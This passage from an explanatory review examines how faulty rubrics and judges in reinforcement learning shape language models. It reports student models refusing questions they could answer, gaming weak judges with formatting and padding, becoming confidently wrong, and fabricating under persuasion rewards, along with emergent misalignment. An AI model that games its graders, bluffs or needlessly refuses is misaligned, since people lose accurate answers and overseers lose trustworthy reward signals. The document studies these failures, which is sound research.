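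The result on false rejections seems to conflict with the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, where false rejections only delayed learning, but the two judges rejected different things. The arithmetic checker rejected a form of answer, such as English text, and the student could give the same number in another form. A student whose judge rejects the right capital has no other correct answer to give, so "I don't know" becomes its best reply. The two studies agree that habits of form spread to new problems, where Egashira and colleagues measured the damage from the word "python".

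Mathematics provides stronger counter-evidence. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model had produced. Each error concerned a single question, yet average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. One possible reason is that the method behind a mathematical answer also works on other questions, whereas knowing the capital of Yugoslavia doesn't help with naming the capital of South Vietnam.

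*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) also found that false acceptances carried over to new questions. A model answered school mathematics questions, judged its answers without a reference, and learned from its verdicts. On separate test questions, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65 to 91 per cent, while accuracy stayed near 20 per cent. A panel of three models from different companies still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even though it required a unanimous verdict.

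Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, and the effect did not appear on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model mostly answered correctly. The mathematical answers came with a short written justification, which gave the student room to learn what looks convincing, whereas an answer of one or two words gives it very little. This difference would explain why the two studies found different results, though neither tested it.

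A grader that consistently rewards wrong answers can change the student's behavior even on unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers in one field, such as law or car maintenance. They tested it on 44 unrelated prompts, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world. As training went on, the model more often expressed malicious intentions or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training.

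The grader in that experiment rewarded answers for being inaccurate, so every reward pushed the student toward inaccuracy. An occasional false criterion among sound ones gives the student no such consistent pattern. Still, the result shows that a "kind" can be much broader than a topic.

### What this implies for rubrics

A criterion that is wrong about a kind of question or a form of answer presumably affects more new questions than one that is wrong about a single fact. If one rubric in a thousand contains the distance criterion, the student would probably learn the false explanation for that question and repeat it when someone rewords the question. But if the model writing the rubrics gives points for a definite diagnosis whenever a question mentions chest pain, the student can recognise chest pain in a question it has never seen and may give a definite diagnosis there too. An error in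 an item that appears in every rubric, like the one that Viswanathan and colleagues added to all their checklists, could affect every answer.

The line between a fact and a kind is not always clear. An explanation, like a mathematical method and unlike the name of a capital, can apply to many questions. A student that has learned to explain summer by the Earth's distance from the sun could use the same idea to explain why winter is cold, or why Australia has its summer in December. A single false explanation might therefore spread further than a false short answer, for which transfer was 9 per cent.

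Yue and Vance's results support this inference only indirectly. Their judges gave each answer a single verdict, without a rubric's partial credit. The main harm Yue and Vance found was needless refusal, not confident error, and the student had an incentive to refuse because refusal always earned half a point. A rubric that gives nothing for "I don't know" removes that incentive, and the student might then give whatever wrong answer the criteria reward.

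Open-ended answers also remain untested. Yue and Vance prepared an experiment with 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories to see whether students would learn to refuse harmless requests of certain kinds. But the judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any category, so students had no category-specific error to learn, and Yue and Vance did not train a model.

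## Why does the student become confident in a wrong answer?

The students in Yue and Vance's experiments mostly went wrong by refusing questions they could have answered. Training can also produce the opposite fault, a student that gives a wrong answer with confidence. Confidence can mean three things here:

- *Answer probability* is how likely the student is to give a particular answer. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same question many times.
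- *Stated certainty* is how sure the student claims to be, in a number or through its wording.
- *Readiness to answer* is how often the student gives an answer when it could say "I don't know".

A model can be ready to answer a question without giving any particular answer a high probability, and the reverse can also happen. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the right date is in autumn. The model was ready to answer every time, but it can't have given any single date a very high probability. Yue and Vance's Llama students did the reverse, refusing to name capitals that they nearly always got right when the researchers blocked the refusal.

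### Reward concentrates probability

Developers often train a student to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as. They maximise

average reward − β × KL

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the price of moving them. The best balance between the two gives each answer

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

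The sign ∝ means that the results must still be divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof by calculus. The formula, which physicists know as the Boltzmann distribution, is older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived it for their own problems by 2007.

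With only two kinds of answer, the formula reduces to multiplying the old odds by exp(difference in reward / β). Suppose the student names distance as the cause of summer in 25 per cent of its answers, which the first summer rubric scores at 1.0, and correctly explains the tilt in the rest, which score 0.5. The odds of the wrong answer are 1 to 3 and its advantage in reward is 0.5. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, and the odds become about 49 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. If β is 0.2, the multiplier is about 12 and the probability is 80 per cent.

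| Wrong answer before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 80% | 98% |
| 1% | 2% | 11% | 60% |

When β is 0.1, the student stops at a 98 per cent probability of giving the wrong answer because its average reward minus the penalty is highest there. If it stays at 25 per cent, its average reward is 0.625 and there is no penalty. At 98 per cent, the reward is 0.99 and the penalty is 0.127, which leaves 0.863. At 100 per cent, the reward would be 1 and the penalty 0.139, which would leave 0.861.

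A sound rubric concentrates probability in the same way. If the correct answer had the 0.5 advantage, its probability would rise from 75 to 99.8 per cent with β at 0.1. A high probability therefore does not indicate that the rubric is faulty, but it is poor evidence that the answer is true.

A model's probability for an answer is better evidence that the answer is right before reward training than after it. A model first learns to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues explain why this tends to keep its probabilities close to how often its predictions are right. Training raises or lowers a whole group of probabilities if doing so would improve the predictions. They reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities matched the share of right answers closely before reinforcement learning and less closely after it. In Yue and Vance's untrained students, answers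 on which at least 20 of 32 samples agreed were right about six times as often as wrong. Under the distance criterion, nearly all 32 samples would come to agree on the false cause, so a user who repeated the question as a check would be wrongly reassured by the consistent answers.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far the probabilities shift, but the pressure to concentrate them remains. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to the aim of maximising average reward. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the answers with the highest reward, although *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an answer with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero. When the reward is simply yes or no, the formula keeps the accepted answers in their original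 proportions. But a real network can easily learn to produce just one of them, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β drives it towards ever fewer. If the judge accepts both a right and a wrong explanation, the student might therefore settle on either.

The formula describes where training would end, but actual training may stop well before that. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, which changes the effective value of β. In Yue and Vance's short runs with a penalty of weight 0.2, Llama settled on only about a fifth of the rewarded wrong answers that it had given occasionally before training, though other rewarded answers may have competed with them. The 98 per cent is a calculated limit for a student with a wrong rubric, not a measured result.

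### When a guess costs nothing

How readily the student answers depends on the reward for abstaining. Suppose an accepted answer receives a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" *a*. If the judge accepts the student's answer with probability *p*, the average reward for answering is *p*, so answering is better than abstaining whenever *p* is greater than *a*. The student does not need to calculate this, because training reinforces whichever reply has received more reward.

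If *a* is zero, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". These benchmarks measure models rather than train them, but developers want good results on them, and Kalai and colleagues consider this a main reason models still bluff.

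"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how sure it should be before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is the required probability of being right. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. For *t* = 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2 points, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above 67 per cent certainty, so a developer who copied this example into a grading instruction would ask for 75 per cent certainty but reward answers given with less. That would be a small specification error of the self-contradictory kind.

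The same arithmetic applies to each claim in a longer answer. Suppose a rubric gives *w* points for a claim if it is right and subtracts *v* points if it is wrong. Including the claim raises the student's expected score whenever its chance of being marked right exceeds *v*/(*v* + *w*). If a correct diagnosis earns 5 points and a false one loses 2, the student gains on average by naming a diagnosis with only a 29 per cent chance of being marked right. Without the deduction, it gains by naming one with any chance at all. A rubric can therefore encourage guessing even if every criterion in it is true.

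Some rubrics can score "I don't know" below a wrong answer. WildBench, a collection of real user requests, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10. Its rubric assigns 3 or 4 to an answer that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues observe that "I don't know" may fall into the lower band. If it does, a student trained on that scale would score higher by inventing an answer, even one certain to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues based this conclusion on the rubric's wording. They did not test how judges score such replies or train a model on the scores.

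The threshold *a* applies to the chance that the judge accepts an answer, which can differ greatly from the chance that the answer is right. Yue and Vance's experiment measured the effect of that difference, though with a judge that had no rubric. Their lenient judge accepted most answers, so answering usually scored more than the half point given for abstaining. On new questions, the Llama student trained with this judge gave 18 wrong answers per 100, compared with 11 for a student trained with the answer key.

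The first summer rubric gives even less reason to abstain. A clear "I don't know" earns 0.2 for clarity, and a clear answer that names distance earns at least 0.7. A student that doubted the distance answer would still score higher by asserting it.

### Partial credit and convincing answers

Rubrics give partial credit so that the student can learn from incomplete success. Mehta and colleagues value this because an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria earns noticeably more than one that meets 15. They also warn that partial credit can reward confidently wrong answers. If an answer fails only the two criteria that require the right conclusion, and all 30 have equal weight, it still earns 93 per cent of the points for being detailed and well organised. A cautious answer with fewer details earns less. They present the warning as a lesson in rubric design and do not report an experiment on it.

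A rubric may reward stated certainty directly. The rubric that Sodhi and colleagues extracted from ordinary users' preferences favoured answers that confidently accept the user's premise, so training on it would reward a student for sounding sure.

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing even when no criterion mentions confidence. In Zhou's experiment, a model learned from its own verdicts on its mathematics answers. The share of answers to new questions that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, although only about 20 per cent were right. When Zhou instead rewarded agreement with the known solution, the judge's verdicts did not become inflated and accuracy rose by 3 points.

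A copy of the original judge also accepted far more of the model's wrong answers after training than before, so the increase was not simply due to the judge becoming more lenient. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before. They were neatly structured but contained arithmetic errors.

Only wrong answers can be falsely accepted, so the judge's acceptance rate cannot exceed the true accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers. At 20 per cent accuracy the gap could reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason at length before answering, it was right about 84 per cent of the time and the gap was about 9 points. The gap can therefore be largest on questions the student usually gets wrong. Even on those questions the effect isn't inevitable, since it appeared in only three of five runs when the experiment was repeated with a Gemma model. Zhou measured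 only how often a judge accepted the answers, not the probability the student assigned to them or the certainty it stated.

In *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026), GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer, following a long grading prompt with worked examples and rules for special cases. A correct answer earned 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earned 0. One student, Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA (questions that require facts from two documents), suddenly improved after about 400 steps. At the end of training, it was tested on a fixed sample of 150 questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had not trained on. The judge marked 31.3 per cent of its answers correct, but only 6.7 per cent of them contained the reference answer.

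The student had learned to write longer answers with headings, bold type and bullet points. On HotpotQA, more than half of them included an invented section labelled "Key context". To test whether this style raised the judge's marks, Su had GPT-4o add this kind of formatting to other models' answers without changing their content. The judge then marked about 11 to 12 percentage points more of their SimpleQA answers correct.

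The written instructions asked for correctness, so the inflated scores came from judge error. A rubric with separate points for context and organisation would reward the same style even with a perfect judge. Su's case is also a single accident, since none of the project's other 15 runs behaved this way and the behaviour did not recur after Su replaced the grading prompt with a much shorter one. The training curves had shown a SimpleQA score of about 95 per cent, and the post does not explain the large difference from 31.3.

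*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models that were rewarded only for changing a receiver's beliefs. Misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, increased substantially because the reward was highest for whatever moved beliefs most, whether or not the method was honest. Rubrics are rarely meant to reward persuasion, but a judge that cannot check a claim has little except its plausibility to base a score on.

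### Calibrated to the judge

An obvious remedy is to reward the student for stating its certainty accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the student give a probability *q* that its answer is right, and set the reward at

c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. A wrong answer given with 90 per cent certainty earns −0.81, and the same answer given with 10 per cent certainty earns −0.01.

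If an answer is right with probability *p*, a little algebra turns the average reward into

p² − (q − p)²

The second part is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the student does best by stating its true chance of being right. The student then earns *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. It therefore gains nothing by choosing an answer certain to be wrong and giving it a low probability.

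Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of them. They used no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measured calibration error by grouping the answers by stated certainty and averaging the difference between the certainty and the share of right answers in each group. A model that always states 90 per cent certainty and is right 60 per cent of the time has a calibration error of 0.30.

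| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained with the squared term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward improved calibration on HotpotQA, but apparently only because the student was right more often. The student's calibration error of 0.37 is what a model with 63 per cent accuracy would have if its stated confidence were always 100 per cent. On other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration worsened. Adding the squared term improved calibration in both settings, with almost no loss of accuracy.

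In the same experiment, the student's stated certainty after ordinary training was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probability it assigned to the words in its final answer separated them fairly well but was much too high overall, because the student had usually settled on an answer while reasoning.

The algebra works for any yes-or-no verdict. If *c* records whether the judge accepts the answer, *p* becomes the probability of acceptance, and this is what the student learns to state. Take the faulty rubrics from the earlier 5 per cent example, where the judge accepts 95 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the correct ones. The average rewards for the question about summer are then:

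| Cause named | Stated certainty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 95% | 0.90 |
| Distance | 0% | 0.00 |
| Tilt | 10% | 0.01 |
| Tilt | 100% | −0.80 |

The best reply gives the false cause with 95 per cent certainty, and the worst in the table gives the true cause with full certainty. A student trained this way would be well calibrated to the judge, which would accept 95 per cent of the answers the student gave with 95 per cent certainty. But the student would be almost certain of a false answer to this question. If *c* is a partial score instead of a verdict, the squared term is smallest when the stated certainty equals the average score, which under the first summer rubric is 1.0 for the false cause and 0.5 for the correct explanation.

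This limit follows from the formula, but Damani and colleagues did not test it, because they graded answers against known solutions. Gupta and Joshi did train with wrong rubrics, which they made by negating criteria, but they report the loss in scores and not the change in confidence. The claim that a wrong rubric makes the student confident in wrong answers therefore rests on a calculation and on measurements made with other kinds of reward.

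### Choosing a confidence measure with faulty grades

Developers can also adjust a model's stated certainty after training, for example with a formula that turns every claim of 100 per cent into 72. They need graded answers to choose a formula, and wrong grades can lead them to choose a poor one. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had two models answer factual questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. For each model and dataset, they chose the formula with the lowest average squared error, using grades from a program that checked whether each answer exactly matched one in a list of references. The candidates included leaving the original figures unchanged, two standard adjustments and a constant.

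When exact match was used to grade a separate set of 141 answers, the chosen rules beat the original figures by 0.239, but when people graded the same answers, the chosen rules were worse by 0.103. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, often because they were worded differently, and had accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The chosen rules therefore assigned low certainty to correct answers. When 80 per cent certainty was required, they let through 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than the original figures did, and stopped only 7.8 more wrong ones.

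For one correct answer, the original certainty was 1.00 and an adjusted version was 0.72. The squared errors should have been 0 and 0.08, but exact match marked the answer wrong, which made them 1 and 0.52, so the adjusted figure scored better. In general, a wrong grade shifts the comparison between two rules by twice the difference in their certainty. The shift favours the less certain rule if the grader rejected a correct answer, and the more certain rule if it accepted a wrong one. When both rules give the same certainty, a grading error doesn't affect the comparison.

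The reversal may be smaller than the first result suggests. On 255 new questions, Feng and colleagues again found that people's grades favoured the original figures, but only by 0.017, with an interval that includes zero. The study also trained no student and used no rubric. Its errors were all false rejections, which made the chosen rules underconfident.

If the rubric used in training accepts a wrong answer, a developer who also tests calibration with it would keep the version of the student that is more confidently wrong. Suppose the rubric accepts distance from the sun as the cause of summer, and two versions of a student both give that answer, one with 95 per cent certainty and the other with 50. A judge that follows the rubric gives the answer full marks, so the squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.25, and the more certain version looks far better. Measured against the truth, the more certain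 version's error is 0.90 and the other's is 0.25.

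## Would a better judge make up for a wrong rubric?

A judge can be better in two ways. It can apply the rubric more accurately, which does not correct a false criterion. It can also be better at telling good answers from bad ones, whatever the rubric says, but this helps only if the judge is allowed to override the rubric.

### Do judges follow bad rubrics?

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured how far a bad rubric misleads a judge. They trained two small models, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, to say which of two answers is better. They tested them on pairs from a part of RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. For each pair, the original model wrote five rubrics in the form of yes/no checklists. GPT-5 rated each rubric from 1 to 5 for how well it captured the purpose of the request and separated the better answer from the worse one.

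The table gives the percentage of right choices on 300 pairs that had both a good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and a bad one (rated 1 or 2).

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| One picked at random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Bad | 39.6 | 49.3 |

With a bad rubric, the Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell to that of guessing, which is right half the time, and the Tulu3 judge's fell clearly below it. The judges evidently followed the rubrics even when they would have chosen correctly without them.

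Part of the gap comes from the design of the test. GPT-5 marked down rubrics that failed to separate the two answers, so a rubric that favoured the worse answer was likely to count as bad for that reason. Kawabata and Sugawara describe the harmful rubrics as vague or misaligned and don't report separately on rubrics with false claims.

### A judge that can reject its rubric

Their remedy is to teach the judge when to distrust the rubric. The training data consist of pairs in which the better answer is already known. For each pair, the model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers calculate how strongly the judge leans towards the better answer under each one:

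margin = log P(better answer) − log P(worse answer)

A rubric counts as helpful if it raises the margin and the resulting margin is positive, and as misleading if it lowers the margin and the resulting margin is negative. Suppose the judge gives the better answer a probability of 60 per cent without a rubric, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 80 per cent is helpful (1.39), and one that lowers it to 30 per cent is misleading (−0.85). One that lowers it to 55 per cent is neither, because the margin falls but the judge still chooses correctly.

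The researchers keep the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair of answers. They use GRPO to train the judge to label a rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before it chooses an answer, and they reward both correct labels and correct choices. After training, the judge discards any rubric it labels misleading and compares the answers again without one. A second model learns from the same rubrics to write helpful ones.

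Kawabata and Sugawara then raised the share of bad rubrics from 10 to 90 per cent. An ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73 to 52 per cent, while the accuracy of the judge trained to reject rubrics fell only from 76 to 70. For Tulu3, the ordinary judge fell from 53 to 39 and the trained one from 51 to 46. The trained Tulu3 judge did slightly worse than the ordinary one when most rubrics were good, probably because it rejected some useful ones.

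Better rubrics helped the weaker model, Tulu3, more than a more critical judge did. Rubrics written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, raised the ordinary Tulu3 judge's average on four benchmarks from 55.0 to 70.4 per cent, while the full C2 method reached 58.3. With Qwen3-8B, the two approaches did equally well.

A judge of this kind can help with a false criterion if it has learned the relevant facts correctly. It could then label the summer rubric misleading, but it would miss the error if it had learned the rubric writer's misconception, and so would a jury whose members had all learned it. The distance criterion would also count as helpful if the people who chose the better answers in the training pairs believed that distance causes summer. The judge also has to keep or discard a rubric whole, so discarding this one would remove the sound criteria for tilt and clarity along with the false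 one.

### Training with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues studied judges that had no such freedom. They trained the student, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO in four main runs. Each run used about 12,500 medical or 19,800 scientific questions, and either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference for both judges. On the untrained student's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of criteria in medicine and 76 per cent in science, while the strong judge agreed on 92 per cent in both.

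During training, the researchers checked the student on 300 test questions every 25 steps. They looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training judge had marked unmet at the previous check and now marked met. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these that the whole panel rejects, counted by weight:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

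If the judge newly credits criteria worth 40 points and the panel unanimously rejects 10 of those points, the rate is 25 per cent. One panel member's approval is enough to clear a criterion, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Students with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with the weak judge, showed almost the same rise as the smaller one.

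The rise in the rate is more informative than its level. A borderline criterion can switch from unmet to met by chance, and the measure covers only switches in that direction, so even a good judge would have a rate above zero if the student had learned nothing.

HealthBench scores support the finding. In medicine, the student trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the student trained with the strong judge improved to the end. The weak judge's own scores did not show this decline, since they were highest at or near the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also propose a signal for when to stop training, based on the student's own probabilities.

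The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and then grouped the explanations. In 36 per cent of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the answer did not state, and in 29 per cent it accepted content that was related but not what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

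Every judge had instructions to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied all of it, so giving credit for a partly satisfied criterion was a judge error. But the rubric contributed to this error because some of its criteria combined several requirements. Splitting those criteria might prevent some judge errors without changing the judge, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not try this.

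### When the rubric reverses the verdict

To isolate the rubric's own faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the medical student model trained with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained student's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent when they did not. The judges were the same in both comparisons, so a better judge of the first kind would not have removed the conflict.

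The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by about one point.

The strong judge still did less damage than the weak one. Across the four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. Even the strong judge's science student, which came closest to the untrained model, won only 37.6 per cent of the rubric-free comparisons.

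The reversal also appeared on HealthBench, where the strong judge's student had improved throughout training according to the physicians' rubrics. Agreement on a benchmark, whether among judges or with experts, does not guarantee that a rubric is right for other questions.

Rubric-free judgement also has weaknesses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports similar comparisons with Qwen3-4B students and two rubric-free judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, in 66 and 94 per cent respectively of the pairs where they reached a stable preference. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1 per cent of such pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90 per cent. The trained students' science answers were more complete but less focused, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more weight to the completeness than to the extra length. The evidence that training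 made the answers worse is therefore stronger in medicine than in science.

### Points for what an answer contains

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics gave too much credit for adding things. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Only 8.6 per cent went to criteria that require the judge to check whether a claim is true or to penalise unwanted content. The imbalance is understandable, because it is much easier to list the facts a good answer should include than all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

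During training, the share of presence criteria that the student met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Its answers became longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. If the rubrics caused this, the specification error is in what they omit.

This evidence is correlational. The researchers did not retrain the student after adding criteria against errors or changing the weights to see whether the damage disappeared. They also trained only once in each configuration.

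### Scoring criteria in groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the reversal to adding up points, which lets an answer make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. In one example, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." A student trained on summed criteria replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that any emergency referral be clear and not buried in a long text. A student trained on grouped criteria replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

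In grouped scoring, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose an answer meets nine of ten one-point criteria but misses the decision that matters. A sum gives it 0.9. If the criteria form two groups of five, it gets 0.5. Under the simplifying assumption that criteria are met independently, the benefit of improving on one criterion becomes

group's share of the total weight × probability of meeting every other criterion in the group

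An easy criterion is therefore worth little while the student usually fails the hard one beside it.

The full method, ProRubric, has a language model sort 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause, which states a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that gives the answer no credit for that group. This moves the rubric from an atomic form, in which the judge checks whether each small item is present, towards an analytic one, in which the judge rates a few dimensions of quality. Chen and colleagues take these terms from educational assessment.

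The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same medical questions with several versions of the reward. In the table, *coverage* is the usual HealthBench score, and *appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the student models did not train on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the scoring. On a separate test, it agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other.

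| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| The same, plus one criterion for relevance and scope | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
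| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the scoring method matters in medicine. A single rating for the whole list did slightly better. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, since answers that were 42 per cent shorter scored hardly any higher.

The result does not rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Adding one criterion, that the student should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered almost as much as grouping did. This would be expected if the original rubrics lacked such a criterion. However, the comparison somewhat favors the added criterion, because that criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria used in the test.

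None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to its level before training. The points for different groups still add up, so the student can still raise its reward by writing more. In science, training with the summed reward lowered the student's score on a more general measure of appropriateness by 11.2 points. Grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of those points, and the rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

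Grouping helps when the criteria are true but incomplete or too easy to trade against each other. It can make a false criterion more harmful. Suppose the summer rubric requires an answer to meet both the distance and the tilt criteria for a combined 8 points, with clarity still worth 2:

| Answer | Sum | Distance and tilt grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear; explains summer by the tilt | 0.5 | 0.2 |
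| Clear; mentions the tilt but names distance as the cause | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clear; names distance and leaves out the tilt | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Muddled; names distance and leaves out the tilt | 0.5 | 0 |

The correct answer now loses its points for the tilt because it doesn't also make the false claim. It scores 0.8 below the top answer, up from 0.5.

The rewriting step might catch such an error, but only by luck. The language model is instructed that some criteria may be wrong and that it should consult a reference rubric, but in all four training sets that reference was the same list of criteria in another format. The automatic checks that follow test whether every criterion belongs to exactly one group, not whether the new description is true.

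### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make shortcuts less reliable by removing a random part of the rubric each time. The judge scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method always keeps at least three criteria and needs no extra calls to the judge.

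One study trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each model's answers to questions from other collections, which had their own rubrics. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics reached its highest score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.2 per cent, around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 per cent.

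The table shows the stronger judge's average score for the 8-billion-parameter students late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| About 60% | 27.7 | not run |

Dropout hardly changed the medical student's best score, but it slowed the decline. The science student without dropout had begun to fill its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists. At 60 per cent dropout, the remaining criteria probably covered too little of what makes a good answer.

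Many rubrics state the same requirement several times, so if one copy is dropped, another can keep rewarding the shortcut. If three copies each have a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which added 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the largest model.

Nearly every figure comes from a single run, so the medical gains, which are small, could be partly chance. The researchers repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical student. Dropping half the criteria gave it a score of 26.2 per cent in the first run and 23.1 in the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, but it also comes from one run.

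Dropout can help when a rubric is incomplete, by making it harder for the student to rely on a few easy criteria. It can't supply the missing ones, and it doesn't correct a false one. The paper's own algebra shows why. If each criterion has a probability *f* of being dropped, then before GRPO divides by the standard deviation,

average advantage = (1 − f) × advantage under the full rubric

Because the factor 1 − f is positive, an answer that scores higher under the full rubric still scores higher on average when criteria are dropped. Suppose a longer rubric contains the distance criterion, and a right and a wrong answer differ only on that criterion. The update favours the wrong answer whenever the criterion is kept, and favours neither when it is dropped, because both answers then get the same score. Dropping half the criteria would halve the number of updates towards the false explanation,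 but no update would favour the true one.

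## How can a rubric be audited by reading it?

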